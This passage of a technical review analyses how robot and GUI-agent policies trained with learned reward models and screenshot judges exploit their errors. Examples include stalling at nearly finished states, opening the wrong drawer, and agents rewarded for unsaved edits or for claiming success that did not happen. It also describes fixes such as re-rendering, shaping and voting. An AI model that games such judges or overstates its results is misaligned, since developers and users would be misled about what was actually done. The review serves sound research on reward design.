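Luo and colleagues first ruled out some simpler repairs. Stopping training earlier limits the increase in wrong-object failures, but these failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" makes the ranking worse. With the average scores in the earlier table, the difference is −.07 for attempts that opened the middle drawer and +.02 for wrong-object failures.

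A small success classifier trained on simulator labels raised success by 15.8 points from the warm start without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave nearly the same result, so Robometer contributed little. But the classifier needed 384 labelled attempts for this one task, and a general-purpose reward model is supposed to make such labels unnecessary.

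The repair they propose, re-rendering, needs no labels. After each attempt, the system does the following.

1. It restores the simulator to the moment of each of the eight reward frames.
2. It moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, and leaves the robot and the named object where they are.
3. It renders the eight images again and gives them to the same frozen Robometer with the same instruction.

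If the robot has pulled the upper drawer, the new images show the arm moving but that drawer staying still. As a result, the average score for wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from .61 to .19, while the average for successes fell only from .64 to .61.

Training on these scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same changes as with the completion reward. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, wrong stacks fell to 0% and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, but their success rate was almost the same as before, at 18.3%.

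Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so rendering again wasn't responsible by itself. They also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Drawer success fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the original 88 successes had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. Moving the objects back removes the reward for disturbing them without penalizing a successful attempt for a small bump.

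Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore and edit every frame, so it can't score attempts made on a real robot, such as those at the dish rack. A developer with such a simulator can often write a completion check directly, and re-rendering did no better than the completion reward in these experiments. With re-rendering, though, the developer has to specify only which objects the instruction names, not what counts as finished for every task. Re-rendering doesn't catch errors involving the named object. If the corn lands beside the pot, the new images still show it there, and the reward model may still accept the attempt.

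The study's tasks are also narrow. In both, the wrong object closely resembles the right one or stands where the policy already tends to reach. The real-robot trials cover only the drawer task, and each reward had one to eight training runs. Both drawer policies began with success rates below 25%, which left many low-scoring failures that training could turn into higher-scoring attempts. A policy that already succeeds in most attempts would have a higher average score, so wrong-object failures on the drawer task would need a higher score to keep becoming more common.

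## Progress rewards that pay for nearly finished or unfamiliar states

In the main drawer runs, the reward model scored each attempt once, on its last frame. Many robot systems compute a progress reward at every step, so that even a policy that rarely completes the task has something to learn from. The way these rewards add up can favour a policy that nearly finishes the task and then stops, even if every progress estimate is correct. Wrong estimates in unfamiliar situations are a separate problem that needs different remedies.

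### How a network learns progress from video

Most of these networks learn from videos of successful attempts, on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the different ways they turn that assumption into training labels.

Some networks use elapsed time as the label, as Robometer does. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, measure it between two chosen frames of an expert video, a start frame i and a goal frame g. The label for a frame j between them is

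|j − i| / |g − i|

The network outputs a mean and a spread, which lets it express uncertainty about how far along the task is.

VIP (value-implicit pre-training) turns images into vectors so that the distance between the vectors for the current image and a goal image reflects how hard the goal is to reach. Other methods learn only an order, as Rank2Reward does from rankings of video frames.

A further group compares pairs of frames. VLAC takes an image from before an action and one from after it, and outputs a positive or negative change in progress. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a VLM on 35 million such comparisons, drawn from about 3,400 hours of robot and human video. If Φ is progress between 0 and 1, the label for a change from state p to a more advanced state q is

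H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / (1 − Φ(p))

which is the share of the remaining work that the robot has done. Going from 60% to 80% gives 0.5. For a setback, the change is divided by the progress already made, so falling from 80% to 60% gives −0.25. With this scaling, a long chain of comparisons can never add up to more than 100% or less than 0%.

Errors can still build up within that range. Suppose a robot hovers without moving and the network outputs +1% of the remaining work at every step. After 100 steps, the accumulated estimate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To counter this, Tan and colleagues added pairs of almost identical frames with a label of exactly zero. They also averaged the accumulated estimate with two others. One compares the current images directly with the start, and the other compares them with the goal.

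Labels based on time or order also count pauses and corrected mistakes as progress. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds comparisons between moments within the same real attempt, so the network can also learn when progress stalls or reverses. With 30 minutes of training on real robots, this method averaged 60.0% success on precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer.

### Why nearly finishing can earn more than finishing

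The obvious way to turn progress into a reward is to give the policy the change at each step:

r = Φ(next) − Φ(now)

RL algorithms usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and Tan and colleagues used 0.99 in simulation.

They derive the consequences by collecting the terms for each state. The progress value of the state at step k appears twice in the sum. It first appears as "next", with weight γᵏ⁻¹, and then as "now", with weight −γᵏ. The difference between these weights is (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so the total over an unlimited number of steps is

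G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ⁻¹ Φ(sₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The first term is fixed by the starting state. The second is a weighted average of progress over all future steps, with the most weight on the earliest. A policy therefore maximises this reward by reaching high progress quickly and staying there.

Take γ = 0.99 and a task that starts at 0%. One policy jumps to 90% in its first step and never moves again. It earns 0.90 immediately and nothing afterwards. A second policy finishes the task in 50 equal steps, each worth 0.02 before discounting. Its total is

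0.02 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 0.79

so the policy that never finishes earns more. The second policy would have to finish in 22 steps or fewer to win.

This comparison assumes that the fast route leads to a dead end, such as a nut shoved against its peg at an angle from which it can't slide down. If the first policy could safely complete the last 10%, it would still gain about 0.06 after discounting by doing so at step 50. That is a weak incentive compared with the 0.90 it has already earned.

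The incentive to finish can also become negative if the last step is risky. Suppose a task is 90% complete, and an attempt to finish it either succeeds or drops the object, which leaves progress at 20% for good. Success gains 0.10 and failure loses 0.70, so trying is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. If the reward were given solely for completion, any chance of success would be worth taking. Removing the discount doesn't solve this problem, which comes from giving partial credit and taking it back.

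A perfect estimator would have the same fault. In all these examples, Φ correctly scores a 90% finished task as 90%, so more training data, a second camera or regular updates to the network would not change the incentive.

Some systems use Φ as the reward at each step. If an attempt continues after the task is done, this objective is the same as the weighted average above, apart from a constant and a scale factor. If completion ends the attempt, the fault is much worse. In the example, holding at 90% forever earns a discounted total of 90, while the policy that finishes after 50 steps earns only 18.5 because its rewards stop there. Robometer avoids this by subtracting 1 per step until success, so that holding at 90% gives a reward of −0.1 per step, but this method depends on a reliable success verdict.

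### What potential-based shaping changes

The standard remedy adds a single factor to the formula:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

This is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, review its history and the failures that led to it. In one, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. In another, a simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles. Both rewards were hand-written, so neither used a learned estimator.

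With the extra factor, the two weights on each intermediate state cancel. Over an unlimited number of steps, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the policy does. The policy that jumps to 90% receives 0.891 for the jump but then loses 0.009 at every step it waits, and the discounted losses also add up to 0.891.

Shaping rewards alone therefore do not favour one behaviour over another in the long run. A separate task reward, such as 1 for completion, has to do that. The next table shows the totals for the two policies.

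| Behaviour | Φ(next) − Φ(now) | Shaping alone | Shaping plus 1 for completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to 90% and stay | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish in 50 equal steps | 0.79 | 0 | 0.61 |

Shaping can still speed up learning, because each good step gets an immediate positive reward and each setback a negative one. A policy can learn from these rewards long before it first completes the task. The policy that is best under the task reward is still best when shaping is added.

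The guarantee needs one more condition when attempts have a limited length. After N steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the policy can influence the first term by choosing where it ends. If an attempt stops after 10 steps because the system wrongly treats 95% as complete, that term is 0.86, compared with 0.61 for a real completion after 50 steps. Forbes and colleagues describe a solution by Grzes (2017), who sets the potential of the final state to zero regardless of how the attempt ended.

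The original proof also assumes that Φ depends only on the current state. Robo-Dopamine's estimate carries over part of the previous estimate, so it also depends on how the robot reached that state. Later proofs extended the result to potentials that change over time, which matters for estimators that developers update during training. Forbes and colleagues extend it to potentials that depend on the history of an attempt, provided that the sum of the rewards by the end of the attempt meets a condition.

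Robo-Dopamine combines shaping with a task reward, and both come from the same network. The policy gets the task reward of 1 when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so the proof guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy for reaching that estimate. If the network assigns 0.95 to an unfinished state, the policy gets the task reward there too, and shaping doesn't correct the error.

### Policies that settled for "good enough"

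Tan and colleagues tested the stalling argument on three real-robot tasks. Policies succeeded in 85.0% of attempts on average with the full system, but success fell to 41.3% without policy-invariant shaping. Tan and colleagues report that, without it, the policy learned to reach "good-enough" states and stalled there without completing the tasks, as they had predicted from their derivation.

This is the most direct evidence of stalling under a learned progress reward. The description and the drop in success support Grade B, but not Grade A, because Tan and colleagues don't report how many attempts stalled, what progress estimates those attempts received, or whether stalling became more common during training. They also don't specify the exact reward that replaced the shaped one.

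Across a larger set of tasks, the simulation results fit the theory. The full system reached 81.0% success on ten simulated tasks, compared with 79.9% for policies trained with a sparse completion reward. Shaping mainly sped up training, cutting the rollouts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate from 560 to 395. On eight real tasks, the gap in success was much larger, at 95.2% against 68.0%. The theorem covers only which policy is best, not how close a policy will get to it in a limited number of attempts.

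Policies can also stall for reasons unrelated to the reward. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that robot policies often stop moving at difficult points, such as just before a grasp or an insertion. They trace this partly to demonstrations in which people slow down for precise movements, which teach the policy to make tiny movements there. A progress estimate would also be high at these points.

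A video of a robot hovering over a socket therefore can't show which explanation is right. Robo-Dopamine's comparison is more informative, because idling copied from demonstrations should affect both the full system and the version without shaping. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare how often policies hover before and after training under each reward.

The evidence for other progress rewards is thinner. Tan and colleagues tested VLAC and GVL on 180 recorded real-robot attempts, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. GVL classified 37.2% correctly and VLAC 33.9%, about what random guessing would achieve. They attribute the low accuracy partly to single camera views in which the robot's hand hides the object. The accuracy figures don't show how often a stalled attempt passed as a success.

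*RoboLongR* (2026) gives a more specific example from a recorded failed attempt at wiping a board. The paper's progress score rises modestly near the end, when the scene starts to look like a wiped board, but stays below the score for a valid attempt. This is Grade C evidence because the recording was not used to train policies. The paper also trains policies with its own reward and with ReWiND, an earlier progress reward, but it runs only ten test trials per task, so the success rates have wide margins of error.

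### Checking unfamiliar estimates from both directions

Shaping doesn't help when Φ is wrong, which may happen in states that the training videos don't cover. Tan and colleagues expect such errors even with their large training set.

Robo-Dopamine includes an optional check based on two of its estimates. The forward estimate Φ_F measures how far the robot has come from the start image, and the backward estimate Φ_B measures how far it still is from the goal image. Tan and colleagues observed that the two agree in familiar situations and often diverge in unfamiliar ones. They measure the relative disagreement as

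d = |Φ_B − Φ_F| / mean(Φ_F, Φ_B)

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. The system then gives the new estimate a weight of

w = exp(−α · d²)

where α sets how strict the check is. If w is near 0, the system keeps its previous progress estimate.

The simulation experiments used α = 20. With a forward estimate of 0.8 and a backward estimate of 0.7, the weight is about 0.70, and the system mostly accepts the update. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.3, the weight is about two billionths, so the policy gains almost nothing from reaching that state. The check is deliberately stricter early in a task, so estimates of 0.1 and 0.2, which also differ by 0.1, get a weight of only about 0.0001.

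Agreement between the two estimates suggests they are reliable only if they make different errors. They come from the same network and camera images, so a state that looks finished but isn't can raise both.

Tan and colleagues don't report an experiment that removes the check. Using only one of the three progress estimates reduced success from 85.0% to between 62.5% and 70.0%, which supports combining several estimates but provides little evidence about the consistency weight. When they skipped the step in which the network adapts to a new task from one demonstration, success fell to 63.2%. They report that the unadapted network sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones. This is evidence of false positives during training, but errors in both directions could also have slowed learning without steering the policy toward any particular behaviour.

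In one test of the finished system, the estimator responded correctly to a setback. A person moved the target board while a robot was inserting a block. The robot missed, the estimated progress dropped sharply, and the robot then realigned the block and completed the task. The policy had already reached over 95% success, so it was no longer searching for states that the estimator overrated.

### Lowering the scores of the policy's own attempts

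PROGRESSOR corrects its estimates during training instead of filtering them. Its reward is

r = μ − 0.4 · H

where μ is the estimated progress and H is the entropy of the estimate, a measure of its spread. An uncertain estimate therefore earns less, but an unfamiliar state can still receive a high estimate with little uncertainty.

Ayalew and colleagues add a procedure called push-back:

1. The policy acts, and the system stores its images.
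2. For sets of start, current and goal frames from these attempts, the network outputs its current progress estimate μ.
3. The system trains the network to output 0.9μ for the same frames.
4. It also continues to train the network on expert videos, with their original labels.

If the network fitted each new target exactly, ten updates would reduce a false estimate of 0.8 to about 0.28. Expert frames have their own labels, so the estimate should fall less for an image that appears in both the expert data and the policy's attempts. Like VICE, this method doesn't need people to judge the policy's attempts, but it also penalizes the policy's real successes, as VICE does.

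The drawback appeared on a simulated task in which a robot arm only has to reach a target position. The policy reached a high success rate within the first 10% of training, but its return then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suggest that push-back kept lowering the scores of behaviour that already closely resembled the expert's.

Push-back helped overall in a comparison between the full method and a version without it on six MetaWorld tasks, with five training runs of 1.5 million steps per task. The benefit was especially clear for opening a door and using a hammer. On opening a drawer and reaching a target, the version without push-back still did better than all three competing methods.

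In this ablation, policies learned less well without push-back, but that doesn't show that they exploited the estimator. The results include the simulator's own reward and the success rate but not the progress estimates the policies received, so readers can't tell from the published curves whether the policies exploited the estimator or it guided them poorly.

The real-robot experiments with PROGRESSOR don't settle this either, because the policies learned from a fixed set of 40 demonstrations per task. A policy that imitates stored actions can copy a failure that the reward overrates, but it can't search for new ones. Half of the demonstrations were failures, such as those where the robot missed a cup by a few centimetres and stayed there. Training weighted the demonstrated actions by PROGRESSOR's scores, and the resulting policies succeeded more often than those that used VIP. On drawer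 recordings, VIP's average rewards also separated successes from failures less clearly than PROGRESSOR's did.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) applies a stronger form of push-back to a policy that learns several tasks in sequence. It trains the network's estimates for the policy's own attempts towards an average of zero with a wide spread, instead of lowering each estimate by a tenth. An adjustable weight controls how much this counts relative to training on expert videos.

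They report that removing push-back clearly lowered success on closing a window, the last of three tasks. They say false positives in unexplored states encouraged reward hacking. However, the ablation measures success and average performance across tasks, and doesn't count high-scoring failures. Like the PROGRESSOR ablation, it is evidence of poorer learning but doesn't prove exploitation.

The paper's closer look at its progress estimates is also hard to use as evidence. It describes progress rising smoothly in successful attempts and staying low and flat in a failed one, but it phrases part of this as what the plot is expected to show. The example also comes from a network trained with push-back, so it doesn't show how an estimator trained without push-back would behave.

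ProgAgent rewards the policy with γΦ(next) − Φ(now), where Φ is estimated progress, and the paper states no separate task reward. Every policy would then earn the same total over unlimited steps. In attempts of limited length, the policy can influence only the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N), unless the system sets the final potential to zero. A policy trained on exactly this formula would maximise its estimated progress at the end of the attempt, so the usual guarantee that the reward preserves the best policy for the task would be of little use.

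### Rewarding only new, confident progress

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both faults by changing which progress earns a reward. Its network learns to compare short clips from ordinary videos and needs one successful demonstration of each robot task.

1. The system cuts the demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and gives each a progress value according to its position.
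2. During training, it compares the robot's latest five frames with all of these clips and picks the best match.
3. It accepts the match only if the similarity passes a threshold for that clip, which it calculates in advance from the demonstration.
4. The policy gets a reward of 1 if an accepted match is further along than any before it, and 0 otherwise.

A policy that jumps to 90% gets a single reward, while one that advances through many clips gets a reward for each, so skipping ahead is no longer an advantage. Staying at 90% or moving back and forth adds no reward. A failed attempt at the last step doesn't reduce the total, because the system never takes back a reward. This removes the incentive to stay at 90% to avoid risk, but it also removes any direct penalty for dropping the object.

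The researchers illustrate the threshold's effect with recordings of one successful and one failed attempt by a robot to fold cloth. For each model, they assigned a reward of 1 whenever its estimate reached a new maximum, then divided the failed attempt's total by the successful one's.

| Model | Failed total ÷ successful total |
|---|---|
| GVL | 0.97 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
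| VIP | 0.82 |
| RARM | 0.50 |
| RARM without the threshold | about 1.89 |

GVL rewarded the failed attempt almost as much as the successful one, and RARM without its threshold rewarded the failed attempt far more. This is Grade C evidence from a single pair of recordings. The shared scoring rule also differs from the rewards these models normally produce, so the table doesn't show how much a policy could gain by failing under, for example, Robo-Dopamine's shaped reward.

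RARM had the best overall success rate in training on nine simulated tasks. Rewarding raw similarity at every step, which is close to using Φ itself as the reward, worked less well. Removing the threshold or making it too strict also lowered success on both tasks used to test it. All the policies received the simulator's success signal along with the learned reward, which gave them an incentive to finish that a frozen estimator alone would not provide. As in the push-back ablations, the published curves show success but not the rewards that failed episodes earned.

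Another approach is to stop using the estimator early. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) found that raw progress estimates from the VLM Nova Pro were noisy, and smoothed them. It uses the resulting reward only in a first stage, to initialise a value function that guides later training, mainly to avoid querying a VLM at every step. Stopping early also gives the policy less time to exploit the VLM's errors directly, although the value function may have learned some of them.

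## GUI agents trained on screenshot judges

GUI agents usually get a single reward at the end of an attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard. An agent gains nothing from this reward by stalling at 90% progress, so the main weakness of robot progress rewards matters less here. The bigger problem is missing evidence, because a screenshot shows only what the open windows display, while the computer's state also includes files, settings and data on remote servers.

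### What the judge receives

Developers give screenshot judges different amounts of evidence. In *Are We Done Yet?*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2025) give the judge only the instruction and the final screenshot. The *ZeroGUI* judge receives every screenshot, but not the agent's actions or text. *Weblica* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, gives GPT-4o the instruction, the agent's actions and the resulting screenshots. Each kind of input helps with some tasks and can mislead the judge on others.

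| Input | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | How the screen looks at the end | It omits changes in windows that have since closed |
| All screenshots | The visible effect of each step | A correct-looking step may have failed, or the agent may have undone it |
| List of actions | That the agent typed a value or pressed "save" | The action may have had no effect |
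| Agent's own text | Answers to questions, or a report that a task is impossible | It may claim a success that didn't happen |

None of these inputs directly shows the contents of a saved file or the stored value of a setting. Shi and colleagues sorted their 321 recorded desktop attempts by the evidence needed to check them. In 192 attempts, the evidence was in a file the agent had to produce, and in 89 it was in a setting or other hidden state. Only 40 attempts, about one in eight, could typically be judged from the screen.

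In one example, the agent had to hide the playback controls in the video player VLC and make the change persist after a restart. The final screenshot shows a window without controls, but it would look the same if the agent had hidden them only for the current session. A GPT-5.5 screenshot judge scored this attempt 0.75, below the 0.8 needed for success, although VLC's configuration file shows that the agent had saved the setting.

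In another example, the agent filled a spreadsheet column from the command line and the open window didn't refresh. The judge rejected the attempt because the column still looked empty. In both cases the judge missed a success, which is an error a policy can't exploit. A more lenient judge would have accepted the VLC screenshot, but it would also have rewarded agents that never saved the setting.

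### Access to the machine doesn't settle what counts as success

Shi and colleagues propose the Interactive Reward Agent, a judge that inspects the machine after an attempt. It still makes some errors even when nothing is hidden.

In one case, a user asked for Chrome to warn them about harmful websites. The interactive judge opened Chrome's security settings, found Standard protection switched on and accepted the attempt, but the benchmark's script required the stricter Enhanced protection. The judge had the evidence it needed but applied a different criterion from the script. The instruction doesn't specify a tier, so a person might well agree with the judge. A policy trained on this judge would receive full reward for Standard protection, and could do so without changing anything if that setting was already on.

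In another case, the agent had to mirror an image in the image editor GIMP. The judge found the flip in GIMP's undo history and accepted the attempt, although the agent had left the save dialog open without saving. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure because a request to edit an image normally implies saving it.

The interactive judge also rejected a video that was playing in full screen, because the playback controls were still visible. The benchmark's script compares the window size with the screen size, but the judge checked neither. All of these errors come from recordings, so they are Grade C evidence.

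### How often judges accept failures

The same recordings allow a comparison between judges. The table includes those from DigiRL and DistRL, two RL systems for agents that control devices.

| Judge | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 95 of 171 (56%) | 28 of 150 (19%) |
| DigiRL | 110 of 171 (64%) | 8 of 150 (5%) |
| DistRL | 112 of 171 (65%) | 9 of 150 (6%) |
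| Interactive judge, GPT-5.5 | 118 of 152 (78%) | 8 of 169 (5%) |
| Interactive judge, Qwen3.6 | 125 of 157 (80%) | 16 of 164 (10%) |

The totals differ because an interactive judge can change the machine while inspecting it, so Shi and colleagues ran the checking script after each judge had finished.

The interactive judge was more accurate overall mainly because it missed fewer successes. With GPT-5.5 it accepted failures about as often as DigiRL's judge did, and with Qwen3.6 it accepted them more often. A policy can exploit only the accepted failures, so on these recordings the interactive judge is not clearly harder to exploit than DigiRL's.

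A more capable VLM didn't make up for missing evidence. From only the first and last screenshots, GPT-5.5 was right in 78.5% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 76.3%, and Qwen3.6, a much smaller open model, in 78.8%. Letting each model inspect the machine raised its accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points.

Sumyk and Kosovan found lower accuracy with older models. They wrote 1,260 tasks for 42 built-in macOS applications and compared the judges' verdicts with human labels. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 73%, depending on the judge and the agent being judged. In *Weblica*, GPT-4o agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time. These figures don't show how many of the errors were false positives, so they are weak evidence about exploitation, Grade C at best.

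The harm from a false positive also depends on how developers use the verdict. Sumyk and Kosovan didn't train a policy, but gave the judge's explanation to the agent after each rejected attempt and had it try again. Success rates rose by an average of 27% in relative terms. If the judge wrongly accepts a failure in this setup, the agent only misses its second try, whereas in RL the same mistake makes the failed behaviour more likely in future attempts.

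### What ZeroGUI's judge got wrong

*ZeroGUI* provides the most useful training evidence because Yang and colleagues measured several versions of their judge and then trained a separate policy on each. To measure each version, they labelled a random sample of the starting policy's attempts by hand and calculated precision (the share of accepted attempts that were real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the judge accepted).

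They then trained and tested policies on tasks in Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and VLC. OSWorld's scripts determined the success rates, so these don't depend on the judge. The last column of the table, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of failures a judge accepts for every 100 real successes in the sample, whether or not the judge recognizes those successes.

| Judge version | Precision | Recall | Policy's success rate | Failures accepted per 100 real successes |
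|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% | 53 |
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% | 94 |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 32 |

The agent's text helped the judge recognise about 13 more successes out of every 100 but also led it to accept about 41 more failures, which supports the decision to withhold the text. Precision was 47.5% and recall 40.4% when the judge saw only the final screenshot, so the earlier screenshots improved both.

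Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives damage training more than missed successes do. Of the three policies in the table, the best was trained with the highest-precision judge and the worst with the highest-recall judge. They suggest this is because the policy learns which actions to repeat from an accepted attempt but gets less specific guidance from a rejected one.

Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with simulated rewards in a game, where they could add similar amounts of each type of error. The ZeroGUI comparison is harder to interpret because precision and recall changed together. The three success rates also differ by at most 3.2 percentage points. On the full benchmark, a single policy's results had a standard deviation of about 1 point over four runs, and results on a subset of tasks would probably vary more.

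The version with the agent's text barely qualifies as Grade B evidence. The researchers observed many false positives on the training tasks and got a worse policy, but they measured the errors on the starting policy's attempts, so the numbers don't show whether training made unfounded claims of success more common.

### Majority and unanimous votes

In ZeroGUI's voting version, a sampling setting makes the VLM's four answers vary. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to combine them. A majority rule gives the reward if the VLM reports success in most of its answers, while a unanimous rule requires it to do so in all of them. The experiments used the unanimous rule, and the ablation doesn't include a majority vote.

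A short calculation shows how the rules differ. Suppose each query accepts a particular attempt with probability q, independently of the others. A unanimous vote of four then accepts it with probability q⁴, and a majority of at least three with probability

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

| Chance that one query accepts | Majority accepts | Unanimous vote accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 80% | 82% | 41% |
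| 95% | 99% | 81% |

The unanimous rule works well against failures that the VLM accepts only some of the time. It also rejects more than half of the real successes that a single query would accept 80% of the time, which fits the drop in recall from 61.7% to 51.1%.

Voting does much less against errors that the VLM makes consistently. If a screenshot looks like a success because the decisive fact is in a file, four queries will mostly repeat the same mistake. Training would also favour such failures over doubtful ones, because they pass the vote more often. Even on the starting policy's attempts, voting raised precision only from 53.7% to 61.5%, so 38.5% of the attempts that passed were failures. Hu and colleagues overstate this improvement when they write in their survey that the vote drastically reduces false positives.

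The judge's instructions could also let an agent earn the reward for a save that failed. They include a worked example in which an agent has to save emails to an online folder. After a success, the emails should be visible in that folder, or there should at least be a saving action. Accepting the action alone is sensible when no screenshot shows the folder, but it doesn't confirm that the emails were saved.

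### Real gains from an unreliable judge

Training on the judge's rewards still produced better agents, even though the judge accepted many failures. The full ZeroGUI method trains in two stages, first on generated tasks and then on the OSWorld test tasks themselves, using only the judge's rewards in both. The table gives average success on all 369 OSWorld tasks and on the 339 that are feasible. The other 30 are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to answer "FAIL".

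| Agent | All tasks, before → after | Feasible tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 17.7% → 20.2% | 11.3% → 15.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 3.0% → 4.9% | 2.4% → 4.5% |

On AndroidLab, a benchmark of phone tasks, UI-TARS improved from 54.6% to 57.4% on tasks with rule-based checks. The 2.8-point gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviations of 1.7 points before training and 2.3 points after.

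The first section's formula for average reward, f + (t − f)p, helps explain how training can succeed with so many false positives. Suppose 30% of the starting policy's attempts were real successes. The voting judge's precision and recall would then imply that it accepted 51% of successes (t) and about 14% of failures (f). Because t is much larger than f, a policy that succeeds more often will earn more on average, unless it finds failures that the judge accepts far more than 14% of the time.

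An agent can also get better at a task while exploiting the judge. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at mirroring and saving an image. It does both in 10 attempts, only mirrors the image in 20, and does neither in 34. If the judge accepts every mirrored image, GRPO gives all 30 accepted attempts the same advantage, about +1.06. If training continues until every attempt mirrors the image, and the ratio of saved to unsaved attempts stays at one to two, the success rate measured by a scripted check would rise from 16% to 33%. The share of attempts that fail this check but are accepted by the judge would rise from 31% to 67%.

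ZeroGUI also skips tasks on which the judge accepts all 64 attempts or none, since attempts with the same reward give the agent nothing to compare. In the example, the task would drop out of training once every attempt showed a mirrored image, and nothing would then teach the agent to save.

The published results can't show whether anything like this happened. They give the success rate according to OSWorld's scripts before and after training, but not how often the judge accepted attempts that the scripts marked as failures. The researchers could measure this without new labels by scoring the same attempts with both the scripts and the judge.

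In another ablation, success fell when Yang and colleagues weakened or removed the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They suggest that the policy overfitted to its training tasks. Exploitation could also explain the drop, because the policy would be freer to pursue the judge's errors, as with Robometer on the drawer. The success rates alone can't separate the two causes.

### Impossible tasks

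UI-TARS got worse on the impossible tasks in OSWorld. The averages in the table imply that it correctly answered "FAIL" on about 90% of them before training and about 70% afterwards, or about 58% after training on generated tasks alone. Its improvement on all tasks was therefore smaller than its improvement on feasible ones. For Aguvis, the rate stayed at about 10%.

Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons. The VLM may lack the program-specific knowledge to detect impossible tasks, and false positives may make the agent overconfident. For example, an agent might look for a setting that doesn't exist, change a similar one and be rewarded.

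Withholding the agent's text from the judge may also contribute, because that text, which causes false positives on ordinary tasks, is the main evidence of success on impossible ones. A correct "FAIL" leaves the task undone on the screen, and the judge's prompt contains only the instruction and the screenshots. Unless the system scores such answers by a separate rule, the judge would probably treat a correct refusal as a failure.

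To reduce the problem, the researchers included generated impossible tasks in the training set. In the experiment on three applications, this raised success on impossible tasks from 22.1% to 41.3% and changed success on feasible tasks little.

The decline is Grade B evidence at most. It was measured with scripts that don't use the judge, but Yang and colleagues don't report how the judge scored the mistaken attempts. The agent may have learned to give up less often because most of its training tasks were feasible. Some of its correct refusals before training may also have come from a tendency to give up, since it completed only 11.3% of feasible tasks.

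### Training with a judge that inspects the machine

The Interactive Reward Agent collects the evidence that screenshots leave out. It works as follows:

1. A VLM receives the instruction and the first and last screenshots, and writes a list of conditions, such as "the file exists on the desktop".
2. For each condition, it chooses a tool, such as a shell command, a document reader or mouse clicks in the open application.
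3. It uses the result to decide whether it needs further evidence, and continues for up to 30 steps.
4. It marks a condition as met only if it has found explicit evidence.
5. The reward is the share of conditions met, and anything above 0.8 counts as a success.

A policy trained on the share of conditions met, instead of the final verdict, gets partial credit. An agent that creates the right file but leaves it empty could earn half the reward. Shi and colleagues' scale runs from 0 to 1, so this design can restore some of the incentive to nearly finish a task.

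The list of conditions mattered. When Qwen3.6, as the judge, could only click around in the applications, without the list or the other tools, it missed many more successes. It often failed to find the evidence and then marked the task as failed. With the full procedure, it balanced precision and recall better than with screenshots alone.

Shi and colleagues also compared rewards from the judge with rewards from scripts. They trained agents on OSWorld tasks with each type of reward, then used scripts to measure success on OSWorld.

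| Training tasks | Source of the reward | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Scripts | 34.9% |
| OSWorld | Interactive judge | 34.0% |
| Generated | Interactive judge | 33.5% |

The gap of 0.9 percentage points between scripts and judge is about three tasks out of 369 and could easily be chance. This is good evidence that the judge's errors did little damage in this run. The judge ran on Qwen3.6, the version that accepted about 10% of failures in the offline test, so a reward doesn't have to be nearly perfect to train a competitive agent.

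The comparison doesn't rule out exploitation. Roughly two-thirds of attempts still failed under each reward, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many of these failures the judge accepted before and after training. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained on an ordinary screenshot judge, so it can't show how much the extra evidence improved training.

On generated tasks, the judge also mostly agreed with human labels. In a sample of 100 attempts, it accepted 23 of the 29 successes and none of the 71 failures. The sample came from an agent that hadn't trained on the judge's rewards, and the judge ran on GPT-5.5 instead of Qwen3.6.

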